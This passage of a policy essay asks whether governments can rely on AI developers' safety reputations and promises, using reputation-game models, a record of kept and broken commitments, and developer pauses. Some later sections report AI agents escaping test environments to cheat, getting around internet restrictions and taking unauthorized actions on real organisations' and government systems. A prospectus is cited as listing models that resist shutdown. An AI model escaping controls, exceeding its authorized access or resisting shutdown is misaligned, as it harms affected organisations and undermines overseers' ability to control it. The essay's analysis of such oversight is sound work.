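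Cripps and colleagues stress that their result concerns the long run and that a patient player can still benefit from its reputation early on. They suggest that the people who deal with the player in turn may care whether they come early or late. An official who inherits a long and comfortable relationship with a developer may need to check the developer more carefully than her predecessor did at the start.

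Officials have a much harder time judging a developer that controls its own record. With the incident rates above, nine clean years would raise their belief that a firm is careful from 50% to about 90%. If an opportunist could hide half of its incidents, reaching the same level of belief would take 39 clean years. This also hurts a careful firm, because its honest record looks much like an edited one.

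The kind of news that officials receive also affects which firms take care. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2009), in *Reputation for Quality*, found that a better reputation gives a firm more reason to invest in quality when customers learn about quality through bad news, but less reason when they learn through good news. In the good-news case, a well-regarded firm can invest less until its reputation falls. Outsiders mostly learn about AI safety through accidents and leaks, so a trusted developer should have the strongest reason to invest in safety, and a distrusted one may stop investing.

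How much bad news harms a trusted firm depends on how conclusive the news is. The incident in the earlier example barely harmed the firm because careful firms also have breaches, so a breach proves little. An internal message showing that managers knowingly ignored a safety rule would be far more damaging, and a firm that expected inspectors to find such messages would have good reason to follow the rule.

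### New owners and new leaders

Some renewed doubt can make a firm behave better if officials have become so sure of it that nothing changes their minds. Mailath and Samuelson (2001), in *Who Wants a Good Reputation?*, modelled a market in which firms occasionally leave and newcomers inherit their reputations. Only competent firms can choose to work hard, and they do so to show that they aren't inept.

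Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that new owners or leaders take over a developer, and that half of these newcomers are careful. Officials who were 99% sure that the firm was careful should now be 94% sure. One incident would then lower their belief to 84%, a drop of ten points, compared with two points when they were 99% sure. The firm therefore has much more to lose from cutting corners, even if the penalties stay the same.

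Too much turnover has the opposite effect. Wolitzky's lecture notes on this model (*Lecture 10*, 2024) explain that if a firm's type changes completely every period, its past reveals nothing about its future, so it has no reason to work for a reputation. If its type never changes, effort doesn't last either, because after a long enough run of success the firm can safely stop trying. At rates of change between these extremes, firms can keep working hard indefinitely if the burden of effort is small enough. Even then, another possible outcome is that customers expect no effort and firms make none.

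A good reputation can also attract a successor who will damage it. In Mailath and Samuelson's model, competent newcomers tend to buy average reputations and improve them, whereas inept ones tend to buy either poor reputations or excellent ones, which they then run down. *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001) studies a market in which clients can't see when a firm's name changes hands. Officials will usually hear when an AI developer gets a new owner or chief executive, but they are less likely to hear that the people who ran its security team have left, which may matter more.

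### When an honest warning looks dishonest

So far, wanting a good reputation has encouraged good behaviour, even if only for a time. In *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003), it encourages bad behaviour. The paper's example is a car mechanic. Half the cars he sees need a new engine and half need only a tune-up, and his customers can't tell which. They know what repairs he did for earlier customers, but not whether those repairs were necessary.

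Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to a motorist, the wrong one is worth -2, and staying at home is worth 0. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the mechanic is a crook who replaces every engine. An honest mechanic replaces half of them, so each replacement doubles the odds that he is a crook. After six replacements in a row, the probability that he is a crook is 77%, and no sensible motorist will hire him.

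Suppose an honest mechanic has just replaced five engines and the sixth car also needs a new one. Replacing it would lose him his future business, while a useless tune-up would prove that he isn't a crook. If he cares enough about the future, he will do the tune-up. But the sixth motorist can foresee this, so she stays away. Five replacements are now enough to ruin him, so he avoids the fifth as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier replacement, until nobody hires him.

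With these payoffs, this happens if more than three-quarters of the mechanic's concern is for the future, assuming that motorists always hire a mechanic who has proved his honesty. Concern for the future helped to sustain restraint in the earlier condition, but here it ruins an honest mechanic's business.

Motorists penalise unwelcome findings. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, a study of vehicle emission inspections in California, found that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed them than to one that had failed them. An honest inspector who fails a car loses business whether the driver suspects dishonesty or just wants an easy pass.

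For an AI developer, the equivalent of a new engine is a warning that its latest model is dangerous. An honest developer warns when the danger is real, while one that wants publicity or favourable rules warns every time. After several warnings, the honest developer may play down a real danger to avoid looking self-serving. Sacks's charge that Anthropic had a "boy who cried wolf" problem puts this kind of pressure on a company, whether or not the charge is fair.

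A correct warning may still damage a developer's reputation. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models an adviser who might be biased towards one recommendation. In any outcome where her advice carries information, making that recommendation lowers her reputation, even if events prove it correct. Suppose danger and safety are equally likely, and officials think a developer is 50% likely to be honest. An honest developer judges danger correctly 80% of the time, while a biased one always warns. After a warning, officials' belief in the developer's honesty falls to 44% if the danger turns out to be real and to 17% if it does not.

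The developer might accept those losses if it cared mainly about the model in question. In Morris's model, though, an adviser may suppress a true warning because she wants officials to listen to her next time. Whether she has a reason to understate or exaggerate danger depends on what officials suspect. If they suspect developers of hiding dangers, an honest developer has a reason to exaggerate them.

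Morris's adviser only talks, whereas a developer that also withholds the model sends a costly signal. The mechanic example is also less discouraging for governments than for motorists, since Ely and Välimäki show that the losses can be avoided when everyone involved has long-run objectives. An agency that expects to deal with a developer for decades has a reason to keep listening, although the official in charge may leave after two years.

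*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) finds that the result depends on customers being free to walk away. It can also fail if customers think the mechanic is likely enough to be someone who always does the right repair, whatever the effect on his reputation. Letting them see how earlier repairs turned out doesn't solve the problem unless that information is perfectly accurate. By this reasoning, mandated testing could help honest developers mainly because officials would have to examine the model even if they were tired of warnings.

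### Recalls and shared reputations

Car recalls give some idea of how much a firm loses when its products disappoint people. In *The Liability of Good Reputation*, Rhee and Haunschild (2006) studied recalls in the American car industry between 1975 and 1999 and found that carmakers with better reputations for quality lost more market share. McDonnell and King found a similar pattern in punitive damages, where the penalty came from jurors rather than customers.

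If developers face the same reaction, the limit in the repeated-game condition is higher for those with good reputations. But car buyers can easily switch makers, whereas a government may have only two or three developers to choose from. Part of the difference may also come from expectations, because people who bought unreliable cars already knew what they were getting and learned little from a recall.

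The size of the penalty is uncertain. Jarrell and Peltzman estimated in 1985 that a recall reduced a company's stock-market value by about twelve times the recall's direct costs. Most of that loss was presumably due to lost reputation. In 1988, Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly re-examined the car recalls and found little evidence of such losses, so officials shouldn't rely on investors to punish a careless developer.

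One company's failure sometimes damages another's reputation. King, Lenox and Barnett (2002), in *Strategic Responses to the Reputation Commons Problem*, compare an industry's reputation to a common pasture that any member can spoil for the others. When outsiders can't tell firms apart, they blame all of them for one firm's failure, as people blamed the whole chemical industry after Bhopal. A careful firm can respond by making itself easier to distinguish or by trying to raise standards across the industry.

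*Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) found that other German carmakers lost sales in the United States after Volkswagen's emissions scandal. Shared reputations can also be slow to recover. *Recovering from a bad reputation* (Nichols and Fournier, 1999) reports that American cars' poor reputation from the early 1980s persisted.

Sharing a reputation weakens a firm's incentive to protect it, because a rival's scandal can destroy it. If the firm with R = 50 and d = 0.9 has five rivals, each with a 5% chance per year of causing a scandal that destroys trust in all of them, the chance of a year without one is 77%. The firm is as patient as before, but this risk lowers its effective d to about 0.70 and its limit from 450 to roughly 115.

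AI developers seem to partly share a reputation. A member of the public who distrusts all of them may not notice which one delayed a model. Specialist agencies such as UK AISI and CAISI work with individual companies and can tell them apart much better. A careful developer therefore benefits from admitting outside testers who publish comparable results, because otherwise a scandal at Meta or xAI may damage its reputation too.

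### How long a signal has to last

Some of these models' assumptions fit AI developers well. A few companies deal with the same agencies repeatedly, and officials can update their beliefs with each release. New leaders and owners renew doubt about a company's type. Officials also monitor companies imperfectly, as in the model by Cripps and colleagues.

The models assume a steady series of similar occasions, which fits frontier developers badly. A developer may face only a few decisions in which safety is really expensive, and the next could involve far more money than all the earlier ones combined. The models also assume that a firm that lapses survives to suffer for it and that the people it harmed can withdraw their trust, but both assumptions may be false after a large enough disaster.

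A developer's safety reputation only has to outlast the government decision that relies on it. Suppose a developer's reason to behave well has a 15% chance of disappearing each year. That reason has a 92% chance of lasting six months, but only a 20% chance of lasting ten years. The same record could therefore justify letting the developer manage access to one model this spring, yet be a poor reason to abandon a testing law.

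Officials can also limit how long they need to trust a developer. They could accept its account of a model for one release, and review the arrangement sooner if the developer changed hands, fell behind a rival or stood to gain much more than before from breaking its word. This works only for decisions that can be reversed. A developer can't take back a model's weights (the files that let anyone run it) after publishing them, so officials who rely on its judgement about that release are relying on it for as long as the model remains dangerous.

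## Whether AI developers have kept their promises

An official deciding how long to rely on a developer's word can start by looking at what happened to its earlier promises. The developer will have kept or broken some, and changed or withdrawn others before they came due. People outside the company can't check a few of them, so those add nothing to its record even if the developer kept them.

| Developer | Promise | What happened | Verdict |
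|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Share information on dangerous capabilities with governments (2023) | Both let a US government institute test their models | Kept |
| Meta | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 (2024) | Published one that month | Kept |
| Anthropic | Not let Claude be used for autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans | Refused the Pentagon's demand to drop these limits | Kept |
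| xAI | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 (2024) | Published a draft on time and the final version in August | Kept late |
| Google | Publish safety reports on major new models (2023) | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its report | Kept late |
| Google | Not build AI for weapons or surveillance (2018) | Withdrew the promise in 2025 | Revised |
| Anthropic | Stop training if safeguards fall behind (2023) | Withdrew the promise in 2026 | Revised |
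| OpenAI | Give a fifth of its computing power to alignment research (2023) | Closed the team within a year, reportedly without giving it that much | Broken, by most accounts |
| Meta | Protect unreleased model weights from theft (2023) | Published too little to show whether it did | Impossible to check |

The developers mostly kept the promises that were easy to keep. Publishing a document or lending a model to government testers takes some work, but it needn't lose a company any customers. Stopping training, turning down military work and handing over a fifth of the computing power would all have been expensive, and the developers withdrew or broke those promises. The big exception is Anthropic's refusal to drop its last two limits on military use. These nine promises are not a random sample, but if the pattern holds more widely, officials can learn little from a long list of kept promises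 until they know how much the developer gave up to keep each one.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed a year later. xAI is not among the 16. The companies promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect their model weights and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated images and audio, publish what their models could and couldn't do, research harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. The White House set up no way of checking whether the companies kept these promises.

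In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits access to model weights to staff who need it. They answered each question for every company using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave a point if a company's documents showed that it had done what it promised. Two of the researchers scored all 480 items separately, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

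The average score was 52%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was only 17% and 11 of the 16, including Meta, scored zero. (A table in the paper gives Palantir full marks on weight security where the text gives it none, which is why Wang and colleagues also report averages of 53% and 23%.)

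The order of the top two companies doesn't mean much. OpenAI beat Anthropic by one point out of 30, while the two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 items, or about seven per company. The order also depends on which promises officials care about. OpenAI earned two points for helping with society's greatest challenges, and Anthropic earned none. Without that commitment, Anthropic would lead by 24 points to 23.

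Scoring companies on their own publications has deeper problems. Only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything, so a company with excellent security could have kept its promise, published nothing about it and scored zero. It might have had good reason not to publish, because a detailed account of how it guards its weights could help a thief. A company could also earn a point by describing a practice it didn't follow. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and press reports, so reports of a broken promise could not lower a company's score.

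Companies also got credit for good steps even when their other conduct worked against the same commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated pictures and sound because they made no models that produce either.

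The main limitation for judging restraint is that none of the 30 questions covers whether a company ever held anything back. The scores measure how openly companies describe their safety work, which is weak evidence of what they would do when safety became expensive. The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed anything, since a company may have tested its models before it promised to. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should report what they did to meet a commitment, perhaps six months after making it.

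### What the Seoul signatories published

Sixteen companies made further commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. This time xAI signed, as did developers from South Korea, France, the United Arab Emirates and China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would describe which risks the company considered intolerable and what it would do as its models approached them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

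According to Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 all released frameworks around the time of the Paris summit. Google DeepMind updated its existing one, and OpenAI reported on its progress. Counting Anthropic, which had published its policy in 2023, at least half of the 16 companies had published a framework or policy, or reported progress, by the deadline. xAI's framework was a draft, which it promised to finish within three months but took six to complete.

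Wildeford saw this as a sign that the industry was taking its commitments seriously. He also thought that such promises could become law in stages, as early airlines' voluntary standards did, or give courts a benchmark for negligence. But he warned that a company can drop a promise whenever it likes and may face no consequences. His example was Google. After its employees protested against a Pentagon project, Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed the promise in early 2025, citing competition and a complicated geopolitical situation.

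The Seoul promise not to deploy a model is much harder to assess than the promise to publish a framework. The companies set their own thresholds and do most of the measuring themselves, so a company that set its thresholds high enough would never have to withhold a model. Governments got useful documents they could compare, but hardly any evidence of how a signatory would act if its model reached a threshold.

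Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that even the simpler promises leave a company room to argue that it kept them. Google released the model in March 2025, and within days anyone could use it. It published a short safety document about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. Google explained that the first release had been experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was meeting them.

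Google published the report, and the White House commitments had set no deadline. But people could use the model before they could read about its dangers, which defeats much of the report's purpose. The delay did not affect Google's score of 77%, because Wang and colleagues had stopped collecting documents three months before the release.

### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they were, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. The company pledged to pause training more powerful models if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute described this pledge as core to Anthropic's safety effort.

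Anthropic first revised a smaller promise, made in 2023, to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would always know what the next level of danger looked like. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because the model might help novices build biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the ASL-4 definition was still incomplete. Anthropic had described the capabilities that would put a model at that level but not the detailed tests that would warn that a model was nearing them.

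An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic had disclosed the change only in a marked-up PDF, and its main list of revisions didn't explicitly mention it. An official who had relied on the original promise would have had to compare versions to learn that Anthropic had dropped it.

Anthropic publicly withdrew the larger promise when it published version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026) reported that this version removed the requirement to pause. Anthropic said it would instead publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of safety goals. It described these as "public goals that we will openly grade our progress towards" and said they were not hard commitments.

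Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Anthropic's policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, a pause by one developer would leave its least careful rivals setting the pace, and the more responsible companies could no longer do safety research.

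Kaplan's reason is serious, because holding back prevents less harm once rivals have released equally dangerous models. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and it could have written this exception into the original promise. Instead, it hoped that others would follow its example, which by its own account didn't work out as planned. Governments had been given a promise that was supposed to withstand competition, and it lasted until competition became intense.

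GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, disliked the change at first and then softened. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it worries that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse. It also notes that the new risk reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. But it considers the reports and the roadmap valuable, and notes a new commitment to match competitors' safeguards if they are more effective and similar in cost.

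thezvi, who regretted the loss of the pledge, made the best case for the way Anthropic withdrew it. If a company realises that it won't keep a promise, he argued, it should say so at once. Breaking the promise officially shows more integrity than breaking it silently later, and much more than changing the policy just before a release. On this view, officials are better off with no promise than with one that nobody intended to keep, since they might otherwise have relied on it.

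The timing weakens this defence. By Amodei's account, Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026, the same month it withdrew the pledge. Nobody has shown that Mythos would have triggered the old pause, and Anthropic then kept the model from the public for longer than any rule required. But an official in February couldn't have known that the company was dropping its pledge just as it acquired its most dangerous model yet.

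Abandoning the pledge seems to have hurt Anthropic only slightly. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than 13 times what it had been a year earlier. Nobody can say how much faster it would have grown had it kept the pledge, but customers evidently didn't leave in large numbers. The timing of the Pentagon's ultimatum probably helped, because it came in the same week that critics were attacking Anthropic over the pledge, and AI researchers applauded the company for refusing to weaken another safety promise.

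Amodei has since made a shorter version of the pledge. In his November essay, he wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", as Common Dreams quotes him. This promise depends on what Anthropic itself believes, so an outside tester's finding that a model is dangerous would not by itself require the company to stop.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

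In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The promise gave outsiders an unusually good way to judge the company because it specified an amount and a period, and because researchers working on the next product wanted the same chips.

The team lasted less than a year. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported soon afterwards, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had never given the team the promised share and had repeatedly turned down its requests.

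OpenAI could still argue that the four years run until July 2027 and that alignment work by its other teams counts. Outsiders cannot measure how much computing has gone to alignment, so the verdict relies on the accounts of former employees. Some of them left unhappily, but they were the people who were supposed to receive the chips.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded. A fifth of OpenAI's 2023 computing power, spread over four years, is 5% of that amount a year. If the company's computing power grew tenfold in the meantime, the team's share would fall to 0.5%. An official who wanted such a promise to keep its value would have to ask for a share of the computing power the company had each year, and for the right to see the accounts.

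OpenAI and Anthropic both went back on their promises. Anthropic announced that it no longer considered itself bound, while OpenAI made no announcement and the public learned of its shortfall from former employees. Officials can plan around an announced withdrawal, but in both cases they did not get what the company had promised.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

Developers did stop some of their work in 2026, usually after something had gone wrong. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. After another agent got around its internet restrictions in September, OpenAI announced a much broader pause covering tool use by its most capable models.

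Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

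Anthropic halted some cybersecurity testing over the summer and paused the riskier parts of its training for several weeks. It moved teams to security work and required each to meet criteria before returning to their previous work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Axios observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some of their work without stopping.

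On 30 November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to pretraining. It moved the start from November to January and could wait longer if the security work went badly. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* adds that research continued on a smaller scale. Anthropic had also postponed some launches and the full internal use of one advanced model, and said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It planned to try waiting 14 days before using a new model to improve the next ones.

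Outsiders can confirm only some of this. Customers can see that GPT-6.1 Astra never went on sale, but not the test results that supposedly kept it back. The Journal's report is some evidence, since it didn't depend on OpenAI announcing its own caution. A government tester with access to the model could repeat the tests. For the Muse delay, outsiders have only Zuckerberg's explanation, and technology companies delay products for many reasons.

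Training pauses are even harder to verify, because no product is visibly missing. Companies that rent out chips could tell whether a developer's machines were idle, but a developer can use the same machines to serve customers during a pause. An evaluator inside the company could find out much more. METR, which had access to Anthropic's staff and internal data that autumn, was well placed to ask whether teams had changed jobs and whether anyone had planned to begin pretraining in November. Neither Meta nor OpenAI is known to have given an outsider comparable access to check its pauses.

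Even a confirmed pause may reveal little about a developer's character. An opportunistic developer whose agents had attacked another company would also have stopped to find out why, if only to limit its legal liability. Business customers also wouldn't want a model that exceeds its instructions. Anthropic's pretraining delay is better evidence of character, because the company described it as a precaution. But Anthropic expected one of its largest suppliers to finish delivering new computing capacity in December, so waiting until January may have been less of a sacrifice than it sounds.

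### Incidents and late disclosures

The incidents behind these pauses also damaged the developers' credibility, partly because of how the public learned about them. In July, OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, after the victim had detected it. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude had got into the systems of real organisations. Two of the three victims did not know until Anthropic told them, according to Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*.

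The incidents were not equally serious. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) explains that OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment to cheat, whereas Anthropic's had internet access because of a mix-up with a contractor. Anthropic found no sign that its models were trying to cheat.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth intrusion, from January, which its first search had missed. The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* also reports that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and that OpenAI chose not to disclose this until Reuters made it public. Anthropic seems not to have known about its own incidents for months, which an official might forgive more easily than OpenAI's decision to withhold what it knew. In either case, she would have been wrong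 to assume that there had been no incidents because none had been reported.

Judging developers only by their number of disclosures would be unfair to those that disclose. Anthropic searched its records although no one had accused it, and it now looks worse than if it had not searched. A developer that never searched would have nothing to report. If officials trusted that developer more, they would encourage the others to stop searching.

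Anthropic lost more credibility over its explanation. Its first account stressed the misconfiguration that had left the test machines connected to the internet. Its letter to Congress went further, saying that the incidents were not "evidence of misaligned goals", as quoted by thezvi. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, blamed a security failure and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company also walked back the letter.

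Both explanations were partly true. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems, but not why some carried on despite evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic first gave the explanation that reflected better on its models, and it gave that explanation to Congress before it had finished investigating. By 9 September Anthropic was calling alignment "unsettled science".

Members of Congress had little way to tell which of these accounts was right. Texas congressman Greg Casar had sent Anthropic a list of questions in August and was unhappy with the answers. Anthropic assured him that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the behaviour. Casar (2026) wrote back that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim while it withheld the logs. Anthropic did agree to give METR broad access to transcripts and to let employees share confidential information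 with it, which partly addresses his complaint if one trusts METR.

Some security experts doubted the disclosures. Marcus Hutchins, a well-known hacker, told Straight Arrow News that OpenAI's statement about Hugging Face was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". A company's account of its own failure can still advertise how capable its models are. Critics had made a similar point about the warnings over Mythos.

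In October, Anthropic reported further unintended actions by Claude, some on the websites of federal, state and local agencies. It considered these less severe than the earlier cases. It had discovered them in late September and told the government's new Super Intelligence Force on 9 October. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the administration announced the same day that it was now requiring AI companies to notify anyone affected by such incidents and fix the problems.

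Officials made a voluntary practice mandatory for every company, which is about the clearest sign of how the incidents affected the government's trust. But their public statement also passed on Anthropic's assurance that the activity had stopped and that nothing similar was happening, so they apparently still had no source other than Anthropic.

### Anthropic on the stock market

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. A prospectus is a different kind of evidence from an essay or a safety policy because investors can sue a company if its prospectus misleads them. The audience is also different. Anthropic has a reason to emphasise what it would sacrifice for safety when it writes for officials, but the prospectus addressed investors, who wanted to hear about profit and are likely to prefer that it sacrifice as little as possible.

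Anthropic's IPO prospectus puts the company's purpose, developing advanced AI "for the benefit of humanity", at the front. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses of "Company Purpose" in the prospectus and notes a warning that Anthropic may not achieve it. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, these risks include models that resist being shut down and new models arriving too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS that Anthropic wants investors to fund a race towards more independent AI even though it admits that safety may not keep up.

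A warning in a prospectus mostly protects the company that gives it, since investors can't easily complain later about a danger they had read about. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that the filing also lists Amodei's reputation among its risks. This suggests that the company expects to lose money if people stop believing its chief executive, which gives him a reason to keep his word, or at least to avoid being caught breaking it.

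*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the most detailed reading of what the filing implies for safety. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. By his reading, the company will accept embedded evaluators but won't otherwise slow down unless the whole industry does. It also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Amodei wants the law to limit the speed of this process.

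The two positions are compatible, because a company can want a limit on how fast all developers move and still race until there is one. But the prospectus gives officials less reason to expect restraint from Anthropic alone. Five weeks after publishing the prospectus, the company announced the pretraining delay, which went somewhat further than Mowshowitz had concluded Anthropic would go by itself.

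Going public won't necessarily make Anthropic much more obedient to shareholders. The founders keep control through a special class of share, and the public gets no say in how the company is run. Investors who think Anthropic is too cautious can sell their shares but can't vote its leaders out. In *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*, Straight Arrow News still expects difficult conversations with investors if OpenAI releases a stronger model while Anthropic holds back. Shareholders also couldn't stop the founders from abandoning caution. The Long-Term Benefit Trust takes over once enough founders have left, but until then the founders and employees together can overrule it. Mowshowitz considers the trust a body for good governance in general, not for AI safety in particular.

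Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers may limit its restraint more than its shareholders do. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. That is about 25 years of sales at the rate of the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.3 billion, though revenue was growing very fast. One set of agreements, with SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Anthropic could put the chips to other uses during a short training delay, but if it withheld its best model for a year, it would still have to pay for the chips while customers went elsewhere.

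## What support for mandatory testing reveals

A developer can drop a voluntary promise once keeping it becomes too burdensome, as Google and Anthropic both have, but it can't exempt itself from a law. A developer that asks for compulsory outside testing offers to give up the freedom that makes its promises hard to believe, so officials might learn more from the request than from another promise.

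Amodei has defended legislation on roughly these grounds. In June 2025 he wrote in the New York Times that Anthropic and some competitors already disclosed how they tested their models, but that their incentive to do so might change as models became more powerful, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. That December, Anthropic said California's new safety law would keep companies from quietly abandoning their transparency commitments, Wu (2025) reported in *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law*.

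But a developer can also lose little by asking for a law. The developer in the earlier example lost 100 by holding back a model alone and gained 60 if the government believed it was careful. Much of that 100 went to rivals who released similar models. If a law made every developer hold back, the developer might lose only 30. An opportunist would support that law to gain the 60 from appearing careful, even if its support were certain to get the law passed.

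Suppose instead that one clause falls especially hard on this developer and would cost it 200. The expected cost of supporting the bill then depends on how much the developer's lobbying raises the bill's chance of passing. If it raises the chance by 10 percentage points, the expected cost is 20, which an opportunist would still accept. An opportunist would stay away only if the increase were more than 30 points. Endorsing a bill that has no chance, or one that would pass anyway, adds almost nothing to the developer's expected costs, so an opportunist would do it too. A company that drafts the bill itself can also leave the expensive clause out.

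Officials can apply three tests to a developer that says it wants regulation:

- Does it support clauses that would cost it more than its rivals?
- Do the bills it drafts in private match what its leaders say in public?
- Does it let outsiders test its models before a law requires it?

### California's SB 53

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, and the governor signed it later that month. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each powerful new model, tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic wrote that the law would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. By Anthropic's own account, the law required little new work from it. The law probably required more from rivals that published less. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount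 Anthropic earned about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026.

Lawmakers had weakened the bill earlier that month by removing a requirement for outside audits, according to AI News' *Anthropic Backs California’s AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking With Tech Opposition*. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version, and it later supported an Illinois bill that did require audits. Both points may reassure an official who suspects that Anthropic endorsed the California bill because the audit requirement was gone.

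CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state, European and voluntary rules, found that the strictest state bills mostly failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Most of the laws that any developer helped to pass will therefore have required little of it. Anthropic's best evidence of sacrifice in this period is the White House's anger at its lobbying rather than the contents of SB 53.

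SB 53 also binds developers only loosely. A developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. The law had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training. thezvi points out that Anthropic had in any case written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, so the document it gave the state isn't the Responsible Scaling Policy it is known for.

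### The framework and the leaked draft

In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough. He wanted governments to regulate frontier models as the FAA regulates aircraft, with mandatory technical testing and the power to block or reverse a release. Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework with the essay. The framework would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Small startups would be exempt, which addresses part of Sacks's complaint about fixed costs.

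Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. An official can now compare the company's public requests with its private ones, and both with what Amodei wrote six weeks after the leak.

| Subject | June framework | October draft | Amodei's November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
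| Main risks | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated AI research | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Biology, cybersecurity, loss of control, other national security risks |
| When the government could block a model | A significant risk of catastrophe remains despite safeguards, or the developer skipped a required step | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people | An unacceptable risk |
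| Who decides | An agency, possibly only through a court | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The government, by a defined administrative process |
| State laws | Override them only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Override rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Leave states free to go further in most areas |

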